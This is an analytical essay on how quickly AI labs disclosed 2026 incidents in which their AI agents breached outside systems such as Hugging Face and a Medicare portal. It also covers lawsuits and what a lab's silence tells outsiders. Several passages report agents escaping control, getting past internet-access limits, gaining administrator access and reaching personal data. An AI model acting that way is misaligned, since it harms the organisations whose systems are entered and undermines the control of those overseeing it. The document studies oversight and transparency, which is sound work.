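| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | 51 to 91 days | Up to 41 days | Up to 122 days |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | 51 to 91 days | 5 to 15 days | 66 to 96 days |
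| Google, Irregular's tests | 51 to 91 days | 49 to 59 days | 110 to 140 days |
| Medicare portal | – | – | 98 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days to OpenAI's notice, 5 to Hugging Face's |

Anthropic and Meta took far longer to discover their cases than to disclose them afterward, so better monitoring would have sped up disclosure more than faster publication could have. Google's delay was probably split more evenly between discovery and disclosure.

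OpenAI has both the shortest and the longest delay in the middle column. It disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of finding its agents responsible, but didn't tell the public about the breach of its messaging system for over a year. OpenAI may have become more open between 2023 and 2026, but it also had little chance of keeping its role in the Hugging Face intrusion secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been looking for the messaging intruder.

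### What was new in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 describes four incidents in which its models accessed outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A syndicated report carried by NDTV calls them "previously undisclosed", and Hindustan Times reports the same. If they were right, Anthropic would have hidden four intrusions for months while announcing others.

The press reports are almost certainly wrong about this. Anthropic announced three such cases on 30 July and by September had added a fourth that its first search had missed. Anthropic and the prospectus both describe tests that involved an outside partner and an error that left the test environment connected to the internet. In August, Anthropic also announced that it was suspending some outside tests, which the prospectus lists as a response to these incidents. If the four cases in the prospectus were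 additional ones, Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts would have missed all of them, or its report of the scan would have been false.

The prospectus reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours and that one model obtained administrator access and reached an individual's personal data. Some of this detail may have been new, and it is useful for understanding the scope even if Anthropic had already published it elsewhere.

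According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, the incidents appear on page 48 of the 335-page prospectus, which does not name the organisations involved. A prospectus is meant to warn investors about what could hurt the company, and that purpose gives the company no reason to include the dates on which it told the victims. But US law can make a company liable for omitting important facts from a prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to argue for including them. NDTV reports that the risk section had grown since the confidential draft Reuters saw.

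### California's count of OpenAI's incidents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and related incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told the state's investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report in An ninh Thủ đô, gives the same two figures. If the figures are right and use the same definition of an incident, at least 54 incidents, or two-thirds of the total, had not been made public.

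No court has tested this claim, but the state attributes the larger figure to OpenAI itself, so an invented number would be easy to expose. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the figure exceeds what outside researchers had found. The comparison with 27 is less reliable because it depends on how the state counted OpenAI's public reports, which can each cover several incidents or repeat one already announced.

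OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. He also said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). As evidence, he cited OpenAI's technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its messages to affected organisations, and stronger safeguards. He said the company would continue to share information with the attorney general.

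Those disclosures don't answer the allegation about the count. The technical report mainly covers one intrusion, and the outside reviewers in practice examined only one week. In the statements quoted, Pusateri neither disputes the figure of more than 80 nor explains why the public number was lower.

There could be a good explanation, because "lost control" covers more than breaking into somebody's systems. An agent that gets past a limit on internet access and reads a public web page has escaped control, but may have harmed nobody outside the lab. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) similarly describes these as cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office blurs the distinction by calling them "cyber incidents".

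It would help to know how many of the incidents reached another organisation's systems, and how many of those organisations OpenAI has contacted. A lab can reasonably wait for a periodic summary to report an incident that stayed inside the lab, but it needs to directly notify any organisation whose systems an agent entered, whatever it tells the public.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents. The California Attorney General presents this as stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's main objection, that OpenAI would not give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state has not published the communications, but if they were messages to affected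 organisations, they would suggest that OpenAI had told a fair number of victims in private.

### Who tells the public first

Labs were the first to disclose three of the nine cases: OpenAI's involving Mixpanel, and Anthropic's and Meta's in Irregular's tests. Journalists first reported the cases involving OpenAI's messaging system and Mythos Preview, and Google announced its case after they inquired. Two victims, Hugging Face and the Australian government, announced two more. The published accounts of OpenAI's cases in Irregular's tests don't make clear who disclosed them first.

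The two suppliers, Mixpanel and Irregular, each told their clients and let them announce the breach first. This is normal and usually right, because the lab knows whom the breach affects. But the supplier may then be the only outsider who knows when the lab found out. Anyone can estimate how long Google waited only because Irregular said it told the labs in late July.

Victims can announce only the intrusions they know about, so the tables can't include a victim that never found out. Hugging Face detected its intrusion without help, although it could not tell whose agents were responsible. The Australian government apparently relied on OpenAI to tell it about its intrusion. Smaller organisations are presumably even less able to detect intrusions themselves.

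People outside a lab can sometimes find traces of hacking attempts that neither the lab nor the target has reported. On 28 September, the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government about apparent attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May, 123 days earlier, and on 9 June. Associated Press reports that the attempts seem to have failed and that Transluce couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents. This case is not in the table because nobody appears to have got in.

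Officials mostly responded later and asked for more information. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI answered that it had already published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that fifteen states also demanded information. It says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which OpenAI says it never meant to do. Official statements can therefore repeat or add errors, even when the request is sensible.

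OpenAI reported the Medicare access on the day the senators made their demands, and disclosed six more incidents just after Representative Casar's deadline. Pressure from Congress may have sped up these disclosures, but OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' past activity that month, and the review would have found new cases without that pressure.

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that labs were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of attacks and similar losses of control. For several of its examples, it cites news stories, some of them based on the labs' own disclosures, so it is not independent confirmation of those incidents. Its "thousands" also can't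 be compared with California's 80, because that figure covers several companies and a wider range of events.

### Why the table can't show whether labs are getting faster

The delays in the 2026 cases are much shorter than the 14 months or more for OpenAI's messaging system, but this doesn't establish that labs have become quicker to disclose. A 2026 incident that a lab keeps secret for 14 months will not become public until 2027 or later, so it can't be in a table drawn up in 2026.

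Suppose labs disclose half of their incidents after 30 days and the other half after 400. Someone who collects every public incident that began in the past 200 days will find only the fast half. The average delay in that collection is 30 days, while the true average is

(30 + 400) / 2 = 215 days

Both figures omit incidents that are never disclosed. To measure a trend, one would have to take all the incidents that began in, say, 2026 and wait several years for the late disclosures.

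The table is also a poor way to rank labs. Anthropic has a row for Irregular's tests partly because it reviewed its own test runs and published what it found. SpaceX, a defendant in the private suit, has no row. Its models may not have entered anyone's systems, or the company may have searched less thoroughly. A lab could get a clean record by searching less, so a count of disclosed incidents means little without a description of how the lab searched.

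The detection date for the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI, and a lab has an interest in reporting a late one. The California complaint is careful to say that OpenAI "claims" it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. If a lab gives its detection date as 20 July instead of 1 July, its monitoring looks 19 days slower, but its delay in disclosing looks 19 days shorter. A lab may prefer this because a monitoring failure is easier to present as an honest mistake.

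Outsiders can sometimes check a detection date against someone else's records, such as a supplier's message, a victim's email to the lab or an alert that an investigator has seen. OpenAI's detection date for the Hugging Face incident has some support because the two companies compared findings on 20 July. The Medicare case has no published detection date, and the only public account of the OpenAI messaging system case comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper.

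## Does late disclosure weaken trust in safety claims?

When outsiders can't check the date on which a lab detected a breach, they have to decide how far to believe its other statements. One argument holds that a late disclosure should make them more doubtful about the lab's safety claims in general:

1. Some safety claims are true only if the lab controls who can reach its models.
2. A breach is evidence about how well the lab controls this.
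3. Outsiders learn of breaches mainly from the lab.
4. If the lab delays telling them, its silence no longer shows that nothing happened.
5. A delay should therefore lower trust even in claims that the breach did not touch.

The argument is about justified trust, which is the confidence that the evidence supports. Most research on disclosure measures public confidence, or how much people actually trust a lab, which can rise or fall for poor reasons. This research can therefore test the argument only indirectly.

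### Safety claims that rest on access

Labs' own safety frameworks support the first premise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes recommendations for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. For models that could replace rare experts in designing new weapons, the argument should also hold for well-funded groups, and this would probably require security at around RAND's SL4.

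Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard meant to make models harder to misuse and to keep anyone from illicitly obtaining the weights. The protections against misuse depend on the security of the weights, since a thief who has them can run the model without the lab's filters. Google DeepMind's framework likewise recommends security levels for models with dangerous abilities, and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview relied almost entirely on controlling who had access.

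Other claims depend much less on access. Anthropic's policy also calls for an argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The evidence comes from tests of the models' abilities, monitoring of their behaviour, and signs of whether they tend to deceive, and it doesn't change if an outsider gets in with a contractor's password.

The policy promises less about telling the public when a protection fails. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and will generally use the next one to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a failure the day after that date could go unreported for about seven months. If Anthropic confirms an employee's report of a breach of the policy and finds a material safety risk, it will promptly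 tell its board and "may provide public notice". Anthropic may announce a failure sooner, but outsiders can't conclude from silence between reports that the protections held.

### What a breach is evidence of

Good controls sometimes fail, so a breach does not prove that a lab's controls are bad. Anthropic writes that it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. Outsiders should worry about a breach to the extent that it would be more likely at a lab with poor controls than at one with good ones.

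If an intruder steals a password, reaches nothing important and loses access within the hour, the breach is weak evidence of poor control and gives the lab a chance to show that its monitoring works. The invented thief who used a restricted model for 60 days is much stronger evidence of poor control, because a lab with good monitoring would rarely miss him for so long. The second premise is therefore true, but outsiders need to know the scope and duration of a breach before they can tell whether it counts for or against the lab. If the lab publishes neither, they can reasonably suspect that the details are unflattering.

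### Who tells outsiders

The third premise is false as it stands. Labs were the first to disclose only three of the nine cases in the previous section. Outsiders also often discover attacks on other companies before those companies disclose them. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) studied 276 attacks on publicly traded American firms between 2010 and 2015. The firms disclosed 143 of them before outsiders discovered them, or at the same time. Outsiders discovered the other 133 (48%) first.

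These counts include only attacks that became public. Outsiders tend to discover attacks that leave traces outside the company, such as stolen card numbers for sale or an intruder who talks to reporters. A spy who copies model weights and tells no one leaves traces only in the lab's records. The premise should therefore be that outsiders depend on the lab to learn of breaches that leave no outside trace, including some of the most dangerous ones.

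Outsiders also depend on the lab for details of breaches they already know about. Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency. The FBI declined to comment. The public knew about the intrusion but had little besides OpenAI's account to judge how serious it was.

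### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out what an outsider can learn from a quiet year. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an outsider starts out 90% confident that a lab's access controls work. A lab with working controls is silent with probability 0.95, and in the remaining cases announces something minor. A candid lab whose controls are failing is silent with probability only 0.2, mostly because it sometimes fails to notice. After a silent year, the outsider's belief that the controls work should be

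(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.98

A secretive lab with failing controls is silent with probability 0.8. The same quiet year then leaves the outsider with

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.91

The drop from 0.98 to 0.91 means that the chance the lab has an unannounced failure has nearly quadrupled, from 2.3% to 8.6%. The table also covers two other cases and shows what the outsider should believe if the lab announces a breach.

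| Chance that a lab with failing controls stays silent | Belief that controls work, after silence | Belief that controls work, after an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Silence is worthless as evidence only in the bottom row, where labs with good and bad controls are equally likely to keep quiet. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. If a lab sometimes hides failures, its silence is weaker evidence, and it gets weaker the more often the lab hides them.

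An outsider's starting confidence also affects how much a year without reported breaches should reassure them. Someone who starts at 50% confidence instead of 90% should rise to 83% if the lab is candid, but only to 54% if it is secretive. Candour therefore matters most for a lab whose controls people have reason to doubt, such as one that has just had a serious breach.

If a lab announces every failure it detects but detects only half of its failures, it belongs in the 50% row. Its silence is weak evidence that nothing failed, even though the lab is honest. Better monitoring would improve its credibility more than another promise of transparency.

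### Which attacks companies keep quiet

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to stay silent about their worst breaches. Investors who know that managers have bad news assume the worst until they hear it, so managers do better by disclosing it. But investors usually don't know whether an attack has happened. In a 1985 model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, this uncertainty lets managers disclose mild bad news and hide severe bad news.

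Suppose investors think there is a 40% chance that a silent company is hiding an attack, and that hidden attacks cut a company's value by 3.5% on average. They will mark the silent company down by 1.4%. A manager therefore gains by announcing an attack that would cut the company's value by only 0.5%, because this avoids the larger markdown, but gains by staying silent about one that would cut it by 5%.

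Amir and colleagues tested this using share prices. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. They found 47 such attacks. Outsiders discovered another 86 that the researchers classed as immaterial. The returns below are measured relative to the overall market.

| | Disclosed by the company (143) | Withheld, then discovered (47) |
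|---|---|---|
| Share price after three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity on a ten-point index | 4.32 | 4.92 |

Neither fall for the disclosed attacks is statistically distinguishable from zero. When companies had withheld news of an attack for at least 14 days, the fall over 30 trading days was 4.83%. The researchers estimate from the 30-day returns that managers disclose an attack only once investors see about a 40% chance that it has occurred. That estimate assumes that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the loss above which managers prefer silence. Without that assumption, the figure could be as low as 20%.

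Withheld attacks were also worse attacks, so the fall in share prices doesn't show that investors were punishing the cover-up. In the 38 cases where companies had published a damage estimate, withholding was associated with a further three-day fall of about 2.3% after the researchers controlled for the damage. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from very few cases. The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of withholding by using differences in state law. Companies incorporated in states with strict notification rules withheld about 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. On this test, withholding by itself had no negative effect on share prices.

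That last result makes it hard to cite the study as proof that secrecy costs companies money, though it doesn't prove the opposite. The strict-state group had only 51 attacks, of which companies withheld about six. The estimated effect was also positive over the first few days and negative over the month, so the test probably can't measure it well. The study is better evidence that companies hide the more serious attacks than that investors punish them for it.

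### Experiments on confessing first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own failure before anyone else can. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, ran six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about an invented politician who had taken a prohibited donation, or an invented doctor who had neglected a patient. In the main experiment, 201 students rated the politician's trustworthiness from 1 to 9:

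| How the students learned of the donation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| The politician revealed it | 4.75 |
| He also explained why he was coming forward | 5.63 |
| He also explained how his team had found the problem | 5.73 |

Across all six experiments, confessing first and explaining the confession both raised trustworthiness slightly. The explanations did not make the person seem more expert, which seems right because even an honest explanation still describes a mistake.

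In *It pays to be forthcoming*, Muzatko and Bansal (2023) had participants read that an online retailer had announced a data breach either immediately after discovering it or two months later. Trust fell further when the retailer had waited. Free credit monitoring and identity theft protection restored some of the lost trust, but participants still trusted the late retailer less than the prompt one.

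However, Cheng and Walton (2019), in *Do nonprofessional investors care about how and when data breaches are disclosed?*, found a disadvantage to disclosing first. Amateur investors judged a company more harshly when it announced its own breach than when the news came from outside, and most harshly when the company announced it after a long delay. Perhaps they took the company's announcement as confirmation that the breach was serious, as the outsider in the Bayesian example would.

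The benefit of self-disclosure also varies with reputation and audience. In *Softening the blow* (2013), it helped companies that lacked a good reputation but made no difference to well-regarded ones. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it worked when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Security researchers who read a lab's incident report are well aware of that, so a lab should expect less credit from them merely for disclosing a breach.

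### How far this carries over to AI labs

The theory is the part that carries over best to frontier labs, because it requires only a company that would lose by announcing bad news and an audience that doesn't know whether there is any. Both conditions hold for a lab, perhaps more than for a retailer, whose customers may notice strange charges on their cards.

The share-price figures are a poor guide to trust in safety claims. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and a breach that endangers strangers may cost the company little. Most of the attacks in the 2010–2015 sample exposed confidential data, such as card numbers and medical records. Anthropic's planned share sale may soon make a direct test possible. CBS News reports that the company's value could top $1 trillion. If the same percentages applied, which is doubtful, the monthly fall would be about $7 billion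 after a disclosed attack and $36 billion after a withheld one. Those sums would give managers a strong reason to want a withheld attack to stay secret.

The experiments have different weaknesses. Students who read one page about an invented politician have nothing at stake and no second source to consult, whereas a government deciding whether to rely on a lab's safety case has experts, time and sometimes legal powers. The effects may go in the same direction for both, but these studies give no reason to expect them to be the same size.

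Customers can also do more with a breach notice than bystanders can. Kesari (2024) describes reducing identity theft as a central goal of America's breach-notification laws. Customers who learn that a thief has their details can watch their bank accounts. Bystanders can do very little about the theft of a dangerous model, so telling the public is mainly useful because it lets people judge the lab and press for changes.

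### Claims the breach did not touch

The fifth premise depends on a connection between the late disclosure and the lab's other claims. The obvious one is that the same managers decide what to publish about breaches and about safety. If they hid a breach because it was embarrassing, they may also hide an embarrassing test result.

Amir and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this connection. Companies that withheld attacks had reported an average of 0.66 serious weaknesses in their financial controls over the previous five years, compared with 0.08 for companies that disclosed attacks. On average, hiding an attack was therefore associated with poorer control in an unrelated part of the business. But the median was zero in both groups. Most companies that withheld attacks had reported no such weakness, and a few companies account for the difference. An outsider who learns of a hidden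 breach has reason to examine the lab's other claims more closely, but not to assume that they are false.

How much trust in a claim should fall depends on who else can check it.

| Safety claim | What outsiders can check | Effect of learning that the lab hid a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has copied the weights | Almost nothing | Large |
| Only approved organisations can use the model | A little, through partners and vendors | Large |
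| The model did not show a dangerous ability in the lab's tests | The result, if outside evaluators can repeat the tests | Moderate, or small if they have repeated them |
| The filters block dangerous requests | A good deal, for anyone with an account | Small |

Outside verification can protect a lab's claims from doubts about its candour. Anthropic says it will work toward regular outside review of its Risk Reports. It commits to a review only when a report both covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that the public can't judge the conclusions. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Below that threshold, more of the company's claims may rest on its word, so a late disclosure would do more damage to their credibility.

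People who object that a breach at a vendor reveals little about a model's safety have a good point. A contractor's stolen password has no bearing on whether the model will refuse to help build a weapon, and a newspaper that treats every vendor breach as proof of a dangerous model misleads its readers. But if the lab has claimed that only selected organisations can use the model, the vendor's login is part of the control that supports that claim. Hiding a known breach would also call the lab's candour into question, whereas disclosing it promptly should leave most of the lab's other claims as credible as before.

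### The incentive not to look

The most serious objection to the argument is that labs that search hard for intrusions would lose the most trust, because they find and announce more of them. A lab that hardly searches can't be accused of delay, since it has detected nothing to announce. If outsiders react badly to disclosures, managers who worry about losing trust have a reason to cut the monitoring budget.

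This problem is worse in the Bayesian example. Belief in a lab's controls should fall to 0.36 when a candid lab announces a breach, but only to 0.69 when a secretive lab does. The candid lab loses more because people took its earlier silence more seriously. Higher trust in quiet years offsets this loss, and belief in both labs averages the original 0.90 over all years, but that does little to help a manager who has just found an intruder.

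Suppose this manager cares only about trust in the lab's controls. Announcing the breach brings trust down to 0.36. Silence keeps it at 0.98 unless someone exposes the breach. Even if exposure reduced trust to zero, silence would be the better bet whenever the chance of exposure was below

1 − 0.36/0.98 ≈ 63%

Wanting to look trustworthy therefore gives a lab little reason to disclose a breach that nobody else is likely to discover. Outsiders who understand this will give a silent lab less than 0.98, so even honest labs lose trust. Honest labs would benefit from rules and outside checks that let outsiders believe a silent lab has no breach to report.

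Part of the reply is to judge a lab's silence by how well the lab looks for breaches. A lab that stops looking is more likely to miss a failure and so stay silent about it, which moves the lab down the table. Outsiders can make this judgment only if labs publish how they search, what records they keep and how often a test intrusion sets off an alarm. A lab that publishes this information and announces three breaches may deserve more trust than one that announces no breaches but doesn't show how it looks for them.

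The other part is to penalize the delay rather than the announcement. American law may be moving that way, as state attorneys general are paying closer attention to late notices. In *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General*, Godfrey (2026) warns companies that the risk from a long delay may rival the consequences of the attack.

It is hard to tell whether a duty to disclose makes companies more secure. All 50 states adopted breach-notification laws between 2003 and 2018, mostly at different times, so researchers can compare companies in states that had a law with those in states that did not yet have one. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* used the same kind of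 comparison and found a significant reduction. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the laws encourage managers to take real steps against cyber risk.

Neither result on breach counts settles the objection, because the counts include only breaches that companies detect and report. A law that improved both security and honesty might leave the count unchanged, while one that made companies stop looking for breaches would reduce it.

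There is better evidence that deadlines tempt companies to misstate when they discovered a breach. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025) examined 250 serious incidents disclosed between 2010 and 2021. In 24% of them, insiders had sold unusual amounts of stock before the date the company claimed to have discovered the breach. These sales rose sharply in the ten days before that date and then returned to normal. Similar companies without a breach showed no comparable rise.

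Some of these sales were presumably innocent, and a sale doesn't prove what the seller knew. But the suspicious cases were more common when the breach was severe and the company faced a deadline, and less common when the company had strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. The companies involved also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail, so a detailed account of the repairs doesn't guarantee that the dates are right. Outsiders can't run this test on a lab whose shares don't trade publicly.

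### Too many notices, and notices that prove wrong

If a lab announced every stolen password, people would soon stop reading its announcements and would likely miss one about stolen model weights. They would also have good reason to react less, because routine notices are weaker evidence that a lab's controls have failed. If labs with working controls issued a notice in half of all years instead of 5%, a notice from a candid lab should lower an outsider's confidence that its controls work only from 0.90 to 0.85.

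Labs can avoid tiring the public with frequent notices by sorting them by importance rather than delaying them all. A breach that undermines a published safety claim needs its own prompt announcement, while minor incidents can be listed together every few months. A lab might classify an embarrassing breach as minor, so it should publish its criteria in advance. Because there are only a handful of frontier labs, the number of serious notices should stay manageable unless security is very bad, in which case public frustration would be justified.

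The case for waiting until the facts are clear is stronger. When a company has to withdraw a reassurance, as Okta and LastPass did, its customers have a reason to doubt every later statement, whereas a late but accurate report leaves them only the delay to complain about. Lin and She's results suggest that a deadline can make announcements earlier but less reliable. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite interviews in which crisis advisers explain that organisations hold back early details because they may have to change them.

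None of these studies compares an early report that proves wrong with a late one that proves right, so the claim that the early error damages trust more is plausible but untested. A lab can also avoid most of the risk of such an error by marking what it doesn't know yet as unknown. In the experiments, people who confessed gained trust by explaining how they had found the problem, without adding details about the problem itself, and a lab usually knows on the first day how it found a breach.

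### When public confidence and justified trust move apart

In the same experiments, students trusted the politician more when he explained the donation, even though his explanations gave them no important new facts about it. He might have deserved that trust, since willingness to explain is some evidence of honesty. But any company can hire someone to write a similar explanation, and once every company does, having one is no longer evidence of honesty. Public confidence could then rise even though people had no more reason to trust the companies.

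Confidence can also recover by itself. *Reactions by actual data breach victims over time* compared Facebook users affected by a data breach with unaffected users, surveying 380 people in its first two rounds. Victims lost more trust at first, though the effect was small. In a third survey of 183 people, the difference had disappeared within six months. A follow-up experiment with 653 people suggested that this happens partly because leaving the platform is difficult, so people who stay adjust their opinion to match their behavior. They may regain trust without learning anything about the company's security.

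Businesses that have built a lab's models into their products may remain customers, and even say they trust the lab, because switching would be expensive. In that case, their renewals are poor evidence that the lab has repaired its controls.

Public confidence can also fall too far. If people conclude from a candid lab's third announcement that it is the least secure company in the industry, when it is only the one that looks hardest for breaches, other labs will learn to disclose less. A lab that wants justified trust should want people to check its claims, even though some checks will go badly and it may become less popular.

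### Which version of the argument survives

Delay alone is a weak reason to distrust a lab's other claims. Suppose the candid lab in the example always waits 30 days before announcing a breach, and that its controls, if they fail, do so on a random day of the year. Its silence at the end of the year is then no evidence about the last 30 days, but it is still as good evidence as before about the other 335. Belief in its controls after a quiet year falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. With a fixed delay of 180 days, it falls to about 0.93. A short delay that everyone knows about therefore reduces justified trust very little, though a long one reduces it a good deal more.

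An unexplained delay damages trust more than an explained one, because outsiders can't tell how long the next delay will be or whether the lab spent the time investigating, complying with a police request or hoping to avoid reporting the breach. They should lower their trust in proportion to how likely the last explanation is, and raise it again if the lab gives a reason that others can confirm, such as a dated request from the police. An explanation that nobody can check may reassure the public, but it justifies only a little more trust.

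Late disclosure weakens trust most when outsiders force it and the lab already knew about the breach. A lab that knew, had time to announce the breach and did so only after a journalist called has shown how it behaves when it expects to get away with silence. Outsiders can no longer assume that its other silences mean that nothing happened. If the lab learned of the breach from the journalist, the late disclosure is evidence of poor monitoring instead. Its silence is still a less reliable sign that nothing happened, but the remedy is better detection. The detection date matters so much because it helps outsiders tell these cases apart, and a lab that refuses to give one after others have exposed a breach shouldn't expect the benefit of the doubt.

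If a lab knew of a breach that bore on a safety claim, and kept it from the public either until others exposed it or without a reason that anyone can check, outsiders should put less trust in the lab's other claims that rest on its word alone. They have much less reason to doubt a claim that someone independent has tested.
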